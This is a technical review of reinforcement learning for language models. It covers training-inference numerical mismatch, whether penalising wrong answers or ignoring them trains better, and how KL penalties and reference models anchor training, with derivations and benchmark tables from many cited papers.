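Training systems usually generate text with one program and calculate updates with another, because different code is fastest for each job. Both programs load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference was small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

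Even a small difference can produce a steady drift. In exact on-policy training, giving every token the same advantage has no average effect. With a mismatch, the average push on each token's logit is

A × (generating program's probability − training program's probability).

Suppose the generating program gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 each, while the training program gives them 0.52 and 0.48. With an advantage of −1, the first logit rises on average by 0.02 times the step size and the second falls by the same amount, regardless of which token is better. So penalties push the model towards the token that has a higher probability in the training program than in the generating program, and rewards do the opposite.

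Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting the group's average reward does not remove this drift. Advantages that sum to zero over a group can still be mostly negative at a particular point in the text, for example after a step that usually leads to a wrong answer. Their method subtracts the average gradient under the generating program's probabilities at each position. This cancels the drift exactly and changes nothing if the two programs assign the same probabilities.

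The strongest test removes the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes VeXact, a text-generating program that matches the training program's probabilities bit for bit. The first comparison used REINFORCE with a single update per batch, so old answers could not have caused any collapse. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. With ordinary software, its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and was still improving. The model's final score on the 2024 AIME was 6.7% with ordinary software and 53.4% with VeXact.

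Both runs penalised wrong answers. GRPO gave a similar result with Qwen3-1.7B. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with ordinary software it fell to about 0.4 or nearly to zero, depending on which program supplied the old probabilities. Training with VeXact also remained stable for two other random seeds and for a small Llama model.

The mismatch and the penalties were linked, however. In the GRPO runs where the training program recalculated the old probabilities, the mismatch distorted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones. A standard measure of how far the policy had moved looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward had begun to fall by then.

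*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the mismatch with a much simpler change, replacing BF16, the 16-bit number format most systems use, with an older 16-bit format, FP16. BF16 covers a huge range but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 has a smaller range but finer steps, and its next number after 1 is about 1.00098.

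The experiment compared BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84% accuracy, depending on the training software, and then collapsed. With FP16, training reached about 99%. Several algorithms that had behaved very differently with BF16 behaved almost identically with FP16.

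Training also stayed stable when the updates used BF16 and the text was generated in a more precise 32-bit format, which suggests that FP16 helped by reducing the mismatch rather than by making the gradients more accurate. The 32-bit setup was impractical because generation took nearly three times as long. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, but that alone would be weak evidence, since a model that is breaking down might also produce larger rounding differences.

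### Old answers, clipping and noisy rewards

Answers sampled from an earlier version of the model can also cause collapse, but limiting their influence doesn't always help. YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B with DAPO on questions about tables and text, and tightened the clipping of penalised tokens, which removed more of the updates for tokens whose probability had changed a lot since sampling. Training still collapsed, and entropy did not fall. Tighter clipping didn't reliably improve stability with Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-4B either.

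Their explanation is that importance ratios vary most for unlikely tokens, so clipping mainly removes the penalties on those tokens, which lower entropy. The penalties on likely tokens remain and raise it. The result suggests that old answers are not the whole cause of collapse, but it is also compatible with a numerical mismatch between generation and training. Marek and Ryabinin found that clipping helps with old answers but not with numerical errors, and YSS and colleagues used separate programs for generation and training, so their runs probably contained some mismatch.

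Noisy rewards have had less direct testing. Math runs collapsed in several of these studies even though the checker for a math problem rarely misjudges the final answer, so collapse doesn't require a faulty checker. Rewards can still be noisy for individual steps, as with the penalties on useful searches. Softening those penalties greatly improved the search agents' answers but barely reduced the share of nonsensical outputs, while rebalancing eliminated nonsensical outputs. In that setting at least, penalties on good steps seem to explain poor accuracy better than they explain garbled text.

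None of these studies varied the penalties and the numerical mismatch together. Doing so would show whether penalties can still cause collapse when the two programs agree exactly, and how much mismatch a run without penalties can have before it collapses. The models were also small. The tests that changed the penalties or protected correct answers used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, while the mismatch tests went up to a 14-billion-parameter model and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

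## Do models learn better with wrong answers penalised or ignored?

Both approaches have worked. On math problems, training on wrong answers alone has preserved a model's ability to find a correct answer within many attempts, while one simple way of training on correct answers alone has reduced it. On search tasks, a method that ignores wrong answers was more stable than competing methods and usually scored higher. The two approaches are hard to compare because methods that drop the penalties often also change how much weight each question gets.

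### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, divided the training signal in two. One copy of the model trained only on its correct answers, each with a reward of +1, and another trained only on its wrong answers, each with −1. Training used 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight fresh answers per problem. The following pass@k results, in percent, are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

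| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

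The model trained only by penalising wrong answers came within a point of PPO on MATH at pass@1. The model trained only on correct answers also improved at pass@1, but from k = 4 upwards it did worse on MATH than the untrained model. At k = 256, penalising wrong answers alone matched the untrained model on MATH, so it made known solutions more reliable without clearly adding new ones. The gap between 53.3% and 46.7% on the AIME is only two problems.

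The case for penalties alone is weaker with Qwen3-4B. Zhu and colleagues trained this model with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone reached 94.0% at pass@1 on MATH, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the original model's 94.5% with the mode switched on. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. In the conference version, they add Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and report the same general pattern.

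### Why the alternatives survived

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how a penalty changes the logits. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is only about 0.01, so penalties do little damage to ordinary grammar and wording in a wrong answer. The freed probability goes mostly to continuations that were already likely under the model. The updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

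Rewards lack this last property. Training on correct answers alone keeps reinforcing solutions that are already reliable, at the expense of the alternatives. Entropy on test questions fell quickly under this training but stayed near its original level under penalties alone. A bonus for high entropy would not have the same effect as penalties, because it lowers the probability of any confident token, right or wrong, and raises the probability of implausible ones.

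This account is persuasive for likely mistakes, but for unlikely ones the squeezing effect works against the alternatives.

The explanation is also incomplete. The two kinds of training differ only in their baseline, so their average updates are the same on freshly sampled answers, and the difference must come from sampling or the optimiser. Suppose a model always solves a question, using each of two equally good methods half the time. If a batch of eight solutions contains five that use the first method and three that use the second, training on correct answers makes the first method more likely. The next batch will probably contain more of it, and the imbalance can grow until the second method disappears. Neither GRPO nor training on penalties alone updates the model on this question, because none of its answers are wrong.

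When the model never solves a question, training on correct answers does nothing because there are none to train on. Penalties still push the model away from the wrong answers it sampled, but without showing it what would work. This may be one reason performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues trained with penalties alone for hundreds of steps.

Their compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the full penalty and multiplies the reward for correct answers by 0.1. In the earlier group with two correct and six wrong answers, the rewards total 0.2 and the penalties total 6. Weighted-REINFORCE did not show the late decline, and on MATH it had the best or joint best score at every k up to 64. The best settings for TOPR also lean heavily towards penalties, but TOPR weakens each penalty as the wrong answer becomes unlikely.

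Penalties may also encourage a model to search longer within a single answer. In *e3*, a training recipe from June 2025, Amrith Setlur and colleagues show that penalising a wrong step the model was likely to take can raise the entropy of its next choice. The model then tries more approaches before committing to an answer. Their theorem describes a simplified setting. The benefit also depends on the model being better at checking solutions than at producing them, because otherwise the extra attempts only make the answer longer.

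### Updating only on the winners

YSS and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their experiments with separate classes of tokens, in which training on all rewarded tokens was stable. Their method, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), uses only answers that score above the group's average. It maximises

(1 / GT) Σ A⁺ min(ρ, 1 + ε), where A⁺ = max(A, 0),

summed over every token of every answer in the group. G is the number of answers, T is a fixed maximum length and ρ is the token's importance ratio. Dividing by a fixed T, instead of by each answer's own length, avoids giving short answers extra weight per token.

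With rewards of 0 and 1, the objective has a simple interpretation. Let q be the chance that the model solves a question. By the REINFORCE formula, ∇q is the average of r ∇log π(y) over sampled answers. Wrong answers have r = 0, so the correct ones supply this average by themselves. WAPO multiplies each of them by its advantage, 1 minus the group's mean reward, which is approximately 1 − q. The total update is therefore about

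(1 − q) ∇q.

It still points towards a higher success rate, but its size depends on how difficult the question is. A question with a success rate of 25% gets a factor of 0.75, and one with a success rate of 90% gets 0.1. This prevents the drift on solved questions, because a group of eight correct answers has no winners. YSS and colleagues also considered dividing by the number of correct answers, which gives (1 − q)/q. That factor is 99 when the success rate is 1%, so a single lucky guess could dominate the update. (The derivation omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Including it would change the factor to √((1 − q)/q), which also grows without limit on very hard questions.)

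They compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that calculates one importance ratio for the whole answer. The scores below are average percentages from each run's best checkpoint, and an asterisk marks a run that collapsed:

| Task | Model | DAPO | GRPO | GSPO | WAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA (search) | Qwen3-4B | no score* | 20.7 | 27.6 | 37.4 |
| | SmolLM3-3B | 32.6 | 31.3 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
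| | Gemma3-4B | 4.7 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| HotpotQA (search) | Qwen3-4B | 16.6* | 30.7 | 41.3 | 45.8 |
| | SmolLM3-3B | 42.0* | 42.4 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 19.7* | 21.1 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.5 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| | SmolLM3-3B | 75.7 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 66.5* | 67.2 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| | SmolLM3-3B | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
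| | Gemma3-4B | 42.7* | 43.4* | 44.3 | 42.8 |

WAPO had the highest score in five of the six search comparisons and in none of the six math ones. Its main advantage was that none of its runs collapsed. On math, where the other methods mostly remained stable, ignoring wrong answers lowered scores by up to about three points.

The results on search tasks fit the earlier finding that many failed search agents make good searches before they go wrong, since WAPO doesn't penalise those searches. But these tasks gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one, so the best of several imperfect answers could count as a winner, which means WAPO doesn't train only on correct answers here.

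The GRPO runs also used a clipping range of 9 instead of the common 0.2, because 9 worked best in tuning. With a range this wide, clipping never stops the penalty on a token that has become less likely. The comparison therefore shows that WAPO beats GRPO without that safeguard, but it is weaker evidence about how WAPO compares with versions that keep it.

Ignoring wrong answers can give poor results. On NuminaMath with SmolLM3-3B, the positive-only method of Zhu and colleagues stopped improving early. RAFT++ also trains only on correct answers but divides by each answer's length, and models trained with it often ended up writing very short answers with hardly any reasoning. WAPO outperformed both methods.

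### Can rewards do the work of penalties?

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising the probability of a correct answer must lower the probability of others. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, call this an implicit negative gradient and argue that it makes explicit penalties unnecessary. A right-or-wrong checker also doesn't measure how bad a failure is, and there are so many possible wrong answers that a few samples cover almost none of them.

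Their coverage argument is weaker for fresh answers, because the mistakes a model samples most often are its most likely ones, which are most worth correcting. The implicit penalty also depends on how likely the correct token already is. In the earlier example, the four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If token 2 is correct, one reward with a step size of 1 raises it to 0.59 and lowers token 1, the main mistake, to 0.32. If token 4 is correct, the same reward raises it only to 0.04. Token 1 falls to 0.50, but the wrong tokens 2 and 3 rise to 0.34 and 0.12, and each gains more than the correct token does.

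Qwen-Math-7B scored 36.67% (11 problems) on the 2025 AIME when trained with Xu and Fang's Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO), which ignores wrong answers, and 30.00% (9 problems) when trained with GRPO. POPO also limits the importance ratios and replaces the KL penalty with a measure of similarity to a slowly updated copy of the model, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from ignoring wrong answers.

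Training only on correct answers can leave important mistakes unpenalised, as an experiment on multiple-choice questions suggests. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training on correct examples did little to make plausible wrong answers less likely. Adding wrong examples helped the model identify these answers, and during a critical phase of training it improved accuracy much more per example than training on correct examples alone. Near misses had the largest influence. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, so it is weaker evidence about POPO than about the general principle.

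*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the same idea by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using them as negative samples. But near misses share the most text with correct answers, so the most informative penalties are also the most likely to cause likelihood displacement.

### Comparing the methods on one scale

Decugis and colleagues separate two choices that most methods make together, namely how to divide the update between rewards and penalties, and how much weight to give each question. They calculate the positive and negative gradient mass of many methods for fresh answers with rewards of 0 and 1. In the table below, q is again the success rate. The last two columns give the factor by which the whole update multiplies ∇q, and the WAPO row follows from the derivation above:

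| Method | Positive mass | Negative mass | Factor at q = 0.25 | Factor at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answers only | 0 | 1 − q | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.1q | 1 − q | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | q(1 − q) | q(1 − q) | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | √(q(1 − q)) | √(q(1 − q)) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| WAPO | q(1 − q) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Power, α = 2 | q(1 − q)² | q(1 − q)² | 0.75 | 0.1 |

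The last method multiplies Dr. GRPO's advantages by one minus the group's success rate. On average it makes the same update as WAPO, even though it penalises wrong answers and WAPO ignores them. Some of WAPO's benefit may therefore come from its emphasis on hard questions.

Decugis and colleagues tested several weightings on programming problems with Qwen 2.5 7B, after supervised training on reasoning examples. The results on LiveCodeBench v6, in percent, were:

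| Method | Penalties | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Correct answers only | None | 29.4 | 45.3 | 55.8 |
| Pass@8 weighting | None | 33.8 | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | Equal to rewards | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Dr. GRPO with doubled penalties | Twice the rewards | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Power, α = 2 | Equal to rewards | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
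| FADE | Adjusted during training | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

Training on correct answers alone did worse than Dr. GRPO at every k, even though in theory the two methods have the same average update. Pass@8 weighting also ignores wrong answers, but it rewards a correct answer only if it is the only correct one among eight. This closed much of the gap with Dr. GRPO, which suggests that the choice of questions matters even without penalties. With balanced penalties, shifting weight to harder questions helped again. Doubling the penalties did not help here. On the 2024 AIME, it raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 43.1% and lowered pass@100 from 81.4% to 79.2%, but both changes are about the size of the measurement error.

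Decugis and colleagues also attribute the balance's strong effect on entropy to Adam, the optimiser used in most training. Adam rescales each parameter's step so that a tiny but consistent gradient can move it as far as a large one. When rewards and penalties balance, the small gradients on the logits of unsampled tokens cancel. If penalties dominate, Adam can use these gradients to make thousands of unlikely tokens noticeably more likely, which flattens the distribution. If rewards dominate, those tokens become even less likely and entropy collapses.

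In their experiments, entropy did rise with heavier penalties and fall with heavier rewards, but output was less diverse when entropy was higher. The high entropy that Zhu and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence of diversity by itself, and their pass@k results are more convincing.

FADE, the method that Decugis and colleagues propose, adjusts both choices as training proceeds. It gives the most weight to questions near the current average success rate. It divides negative advantages by

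δ = 1 + H − H*, limited to the range from 0.3 to 1,

where H is the current entropy and H* is a target. With a target of 1.0 and an entropy of 0.6, δ is 0.6 and penalties become about 1.7 times as strong. Above the target, rewards and penalties balance. On LiveCodeBench v6 with a 32-billion-parameter model, FADE reached 63.1% at pass@1 and Dr. GRPO reached 62.0%, a difference smaller than the error margins.

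### What could explain the disagreement

The answer depends partly on whether models are judged by pass@1 or pass@k. Zhu and colleagues found that positive-only training did well at pass@1 but badly at pass@k. WAPO also ignores wrong answers, but it doesn't fit this pattern. After training on NuminaMath, Qwen3-4B scored 36–38% at pass@1 on the 2025 AIME with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO. At pass@32, WAPO led by 76.7% to 70.0%, or 23 problems to 21. Ignoring wrong answers therefore doesn't always favour pass@1 over pass@k. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it can't show whether WAPO preserved all of the original diversity.

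The table of gradient masses suggests that the difference between WAPO and simpler positive-only training could come from how the methods weight questions, but this is still conjecture. Comparing WAPO directly with the power method at α = 2 would test it, since their average updates match and only one of them uses penalties.

Training length matters at least when models are trained with penalties alone, which helped early and then failed in both the runs of Zhu and colleagues and the token experiments of YSS and colleagues. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, a paper from October 2025, describes two stages of training that could make short and long runs look different. At first, training mostly reinforces good answers that the model already samples often, while the probabilities of better but rare answers hardly change. Once the familiar answers approach their maximum probability,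 an occasional sample of a rare answer can start to displace them. Too much reinforcement in the first stage may remove the rare answers before the second begins. If this account is right, relying on penalties could keep the rare answers available for longer, but the late decline under penalties alone limits how far that strategy can go.

Old data probably does not explain why Zhu and colleagues disagree with YSS and colleagues. Arnal and colleagues showed that training on stored answers calls for more weight on rewards than on penalties, but both other teams sampled new answers for each batch and split the batch into four parts for updates. They differed much more in their clipping than in the age of their data.

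The success rate is a plausible factor. For OTT-QA, YSS and colleagues kept only questions that a Qwen model solved at least once in six attempts but less than half the time. Most answers to such questions are wrong, so training penalises many attempts that are partly sound. But the researchers did not vary the success rate on a fixed task, and searching for documents differs from solving equations in many other ways.

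Model family seems less important than the task, since WAPO had an advantage with all three families on search tasks and with none on math. The quality of a model's correct answers may matter more. Decugis and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers were more alike internally than its wrong answers, and they penalised wrong answers more strongly for this model than for the 32-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a small model's correct answers rely on a few fragile patterns, which rewards alone would reinforce. The two models also differed in their earlier training, so size may not be the cause.

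The reliability of the checker could also determine which answers are worth learning from. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers whose "wrong" verdicts are trustworthy but whose "right" verdicts may not be. Its method, NOPO, trains only on answers that the checker rejects and adjusts the penalty according to how many answers in the group pass. NOPO had the best average pass@16 among the reinforcement learning methods on both models tested, with Weighted-REINFORCE second, and ranked first in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where GRPO did better. The checker caught the smallest share of wrong answers on that benchmark, so NOPO had few penalties to learn from.

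## What does a reference model hold in place?

A KL penalty gives training a definite endpoint, where wrong answers still have a probability above zero and equally good correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Rewarding correct answers does not by itself produce either result. In practice, the penalty's effect depends on its strength, how old the answers are, and how it is coded, because one common implementation has no effect on average.

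### The best policy under the penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. That worth is r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

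π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, so there is only one best policy.

Suppose the reference model answers a question wrongly 40% of the time, and rewards are 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) before rescaling. At β = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and the total probability of wrong answers falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.718), or about 20%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the probability falls to 0.003%. At 0.04, the strength used in *DeepSeekMath*, it would fall to about 1 in 100 billion. At such strengths, the probability left on wrong answers is too small to matter much in itself.

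The floor matters more when the checker is unreliable. If a checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training without a penalty eventually makes all answers wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that a KL penalty of any strength replaces this outcome with a single stable mix of right and wrong answers, although a very weak penalty can still leave almost all answers wrong. For example, if the checker accepts wrong answers 10 percentage points more often than right ones and β is 0.1, the formula above gives 64% wrong answers instead of 100%.

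### The mix of correct answers

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. Yao and colleagues write the result as

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem by long multiplication in 45% of attempts and by rounding in 15%, and both earn the same reward, the trained model will still use long multiplication three times as often as rounding, whatever the value of β.

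Without the KL penalty, the objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers. If two methods both produce correct answers and their total probability is fixed, the expected reward is the same whether the model uses them equally, favours one three to one, or loses one completely. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) describe this objective as linear in the probabilities in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. Nothing in it opposes squeezing, or the drift towards whichever method happens to be more common in a batch. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of equally good outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning, and that dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome is a better remedy.

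The KL penalty's opposition is weak at the usual values of β. In the example, a model that gives up rounding entirely scores β log(4/3), or 0.29β, below the best policy. At β = 0.04, that is equivalent to losing about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, which noisy updates could easily outweigh for a while.

A stronger penalty can preserve the mix of correct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO at six penalty strengths, using the initial model as the reference. On the PantryPlan task, the initial model scored 0.91 on a measure of diversity among correct solutions. With β at 0.3, the trained model scored 0.931 and reached a pass@8 of 82.5%. A rival method, which rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training, scored 0.557 for diversity with a pass@8 of 79.7%. The initial model was already diverse on this task,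 so the penalty had diversity to preserve. On another task, the same penalty strength greatly reduced accuracy.

The formula preserves proportions only between answers with equal rewards. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If those success rates are fixed, each strategy can be treated as a single answer with a reward of 0.9 or 0.8. The weaker strategy's share falls from 50% to 7.6% at β = 0.04, and to 0.005% at β = 0.01.

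Swapping the two models in the divergence reduces this effect. The swapped divergence, Σ π_ref(y) log( π_ref(y) / π(y) ), grows without limit as the policy's probability of any output the reference model can produce approaches zero. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "forward" and which "reverse".) But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the weaker strategies together keep at most β times their original share, divided by the gap in success rates. At β = 0.01, this limit is 5% in this example.

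The result changes if training can also remove the mistakes within each strategy. Of all the reference model's answers, 45% are correct and use the first strategy, and 40% are correct and use the second. The KL-penalised optimum preserves this ratio, which gives a split of about 53 to 47. A modest difference in success rates therefore threatens diversity mainly when training can switch the model between strategies more easily than it can fix mistakes in the weaker one.

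Preserving the reference proportions also keeps a rare correct answer rare among the correct ones, which *SAGE* (2026) treats as a limit on exploration.

### When stored penalties outweigh rewards

The floor under wrong answers assumes that the model trains on fresh answers or on correctly reweighted old ones. With stored answers, training has no stable point once the total weight Q of the penalties exceeds the total weight P of the rewards. Huo and colleagues prove that a strong enough pull towards the reference model restores one. The pull grows in proportion to the distance from the reference model, with strength γ. If P is larger than Q, a stable point exists for any γ, including zero. If they are equal, any positive γ is enough. If Q is larger, γ must exceed Q − P.

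In their linear setting the resting point is

m = (P m₊ − Q m₋ + γ m_ref) / (P − Q + γ),

where m₊, m₋ and m_ref are the averages of the rewarded, penalised and reference choices. Take the earlier controller, whose good choices average 2 and bad ones 1, and let the reference average 1.5. With P = 1 and Q = 1.5, the threshold for γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.6 the controller settles at 14, at γ = 1 it settles at 4, and at γ = 2 it settles at about 2.3. An anchor just above the threshold therefore makes training stable in a technical sense but leaves the controller far from any choice in its data.

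With a softmax, the anchor must also be strong enough, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the group with two correct and six wrong answers, the rewards and penalties each average 0.1875 per answer. If these answers were held fixed and the reference model solved the question 25% of the time, the success rate would settle at 0.25 + 0.1875/γ, which is 62.5% at γ = 0.5. Below γ = 0.25 the formula gives more than 100%, so the logits move apart without limit despite the anchor.

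This calculation uses the pull that the swapped divergence produces, which is γ times the gap between the reference and current probabilities. The ordinary KL penalty, however strong, can't stop the drift on frozen data. If the reference model is wrong 40% of the time, eliminating the wrong answers adds at most β log(1/0.6), or 0.51β, to the penalty, whereas the training objective improves without limit as a stored wrong answer becomes less likely.

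Cao and colleagues analyse a different use of the KL term that does work with stored answers. It replaces each answer's reward with

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

and then subtracts the group's average as usual. As a wrong answer becomes less likely, its adjusted reward rises. With β at 0.1, it catches up with the correct answers once the odds against it have grown by a factor of 22,000. At that point every advantage in the group is zero and the penalty has switched itself off. If the wrong answer falls any further, its advantage becomes positive and training raises it again.

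They also prove that the best policy is a resting point of training on old answers only if the update either weights whole answers by their importance ratios or combines the KL term with a baseline equal to the best achievable value of the adjusted reward. Whole-answer ratios become extremely noisy in long texts. The group average supplies the required baseline because all adjusted rewards are equal at the best policy. The proof assumes that each action has a fixed result, as it does when a model writes text, so it doesn't cover agents whose environment responds at random.

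### Pulling and gating

Other methods use the reference model as a gate, reducing the penalty on a wrong answer once its probability has fallen far enough below the probability the reference model gives it. The gate limits the damage from further penalties, but it doesn't raise a probability that has already fallen too far, and it has no effect on answers outside the training data.

DPO works this way. Write a for the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). The DPO update for a pair of answers has the weight

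1 / (1 + exp( β (a_preferred − a_rejected) )).

The weight starts at 0.5. With β at 0.1, if the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 50 and the preferred answer's stays the same, the weight drops to 0.007. But if both fall by 50, the weight stays at 0.5. It depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can't prevent the joint decline that Ren and Sutherland observed.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, removed the preferred answer from the formula. Their aim was unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. The standard method at the time was gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the unwanted text at full strength for as long as training continues. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) multiplies each of these updates by

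2π(y)^β / ( π(y)^β + π_ref(y)^β ).

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.89 for a text that is ten times less likely than under the reference model, and 0.18 for one that is ten billion times less likely. A 200-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely when each of its tokens becomes about 11% less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

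Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. Doubling the length of a long run therefore doubles the distance under gradient ascent but adds a roughly constant amount under NPO. The parameters still never settle under NPO, but it takes far longer to damage the model.

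They tested this on TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors with 20 questions on each. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters first learned all the answers and then had to forget some of them. To pass, the model's outputs had to be statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest after six steps and then deteriorated quickly. Models unlearned this way often wrote gibberish. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed the test. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With tuned weights, this combination also passed at 50% and 90%.

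The extra training on retained data gives the model something to move towards. Increasing the weight of this training from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general abilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. The results therefore support gating combined with positive examples more strongly than gating alone.

Once an answer is well below its reference probability, NPO's weight is approximately 2(π/π_ref)^β. The tapers in TOPR and DRPO, which are later reinforcement learning methods, have the same form. NPO also remains in use for unlearning. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent and attributes its stability to the shrinking weight.

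### A lower baseline as an anchor

A training program can have an anchor without storing a reference model. AsymRE gets one by lowering the baseline. In the group of eight, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.15 raises every answer's advantage by 0.1. This has the same effect as keeping the usual advantages and also training the model, with a weight of 0.1, to imitate all eight answers, including the six wrong ones. The imitation pulls the model towards the sampling policy, as Le Roux and colleagues and Yao and colleagues described.

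In an October 2026 paper, Cao and colleagues prove a formal version of this interpretation. They combine the lower baseline with the KL-adjusted reward, which the original AsymRE left out. Without the lower baseline, their proof that training finds a good policy requires data covering the behaviour of every policy the model could learn. Adding it guarantees that the trained model does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly.

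A model can easily overestimate the rewards of rarely tested answers, so imitating the data helps by keeping it close to answers whose rewards are known. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this pessimism. The reduction in the baseline should shrink as the data grow, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. The theorem also requires that a suitable blend of any two learnable policies is itself learnable, which is hard to check for a language model.

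The imitation pull preserves the mix of correct answers less well than a KL penalty does. Suppose two correct answers make up 15% and 10% of the data, and the rest is wrong. A KL penalty that uses the sampling policy as its reference would keep their 60:40 split. Arnal and colleagues' formula for AsymRE without a KL term keeps that split only with a baseline of 0, at which wrong answers are not penalized. A baseline of 0.15 gives about 71:29, and at the average reward of 0.25 the less common answer disappears.

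The anchor also moves, because it pulls the model towards whichever policy generated the current data. If training keeps sampling new answers, the anchor follows the model instead of holding it near its starting point. When every answer is sampled from the current model, the anchor has no effect on average, like any other shift in the baseline.

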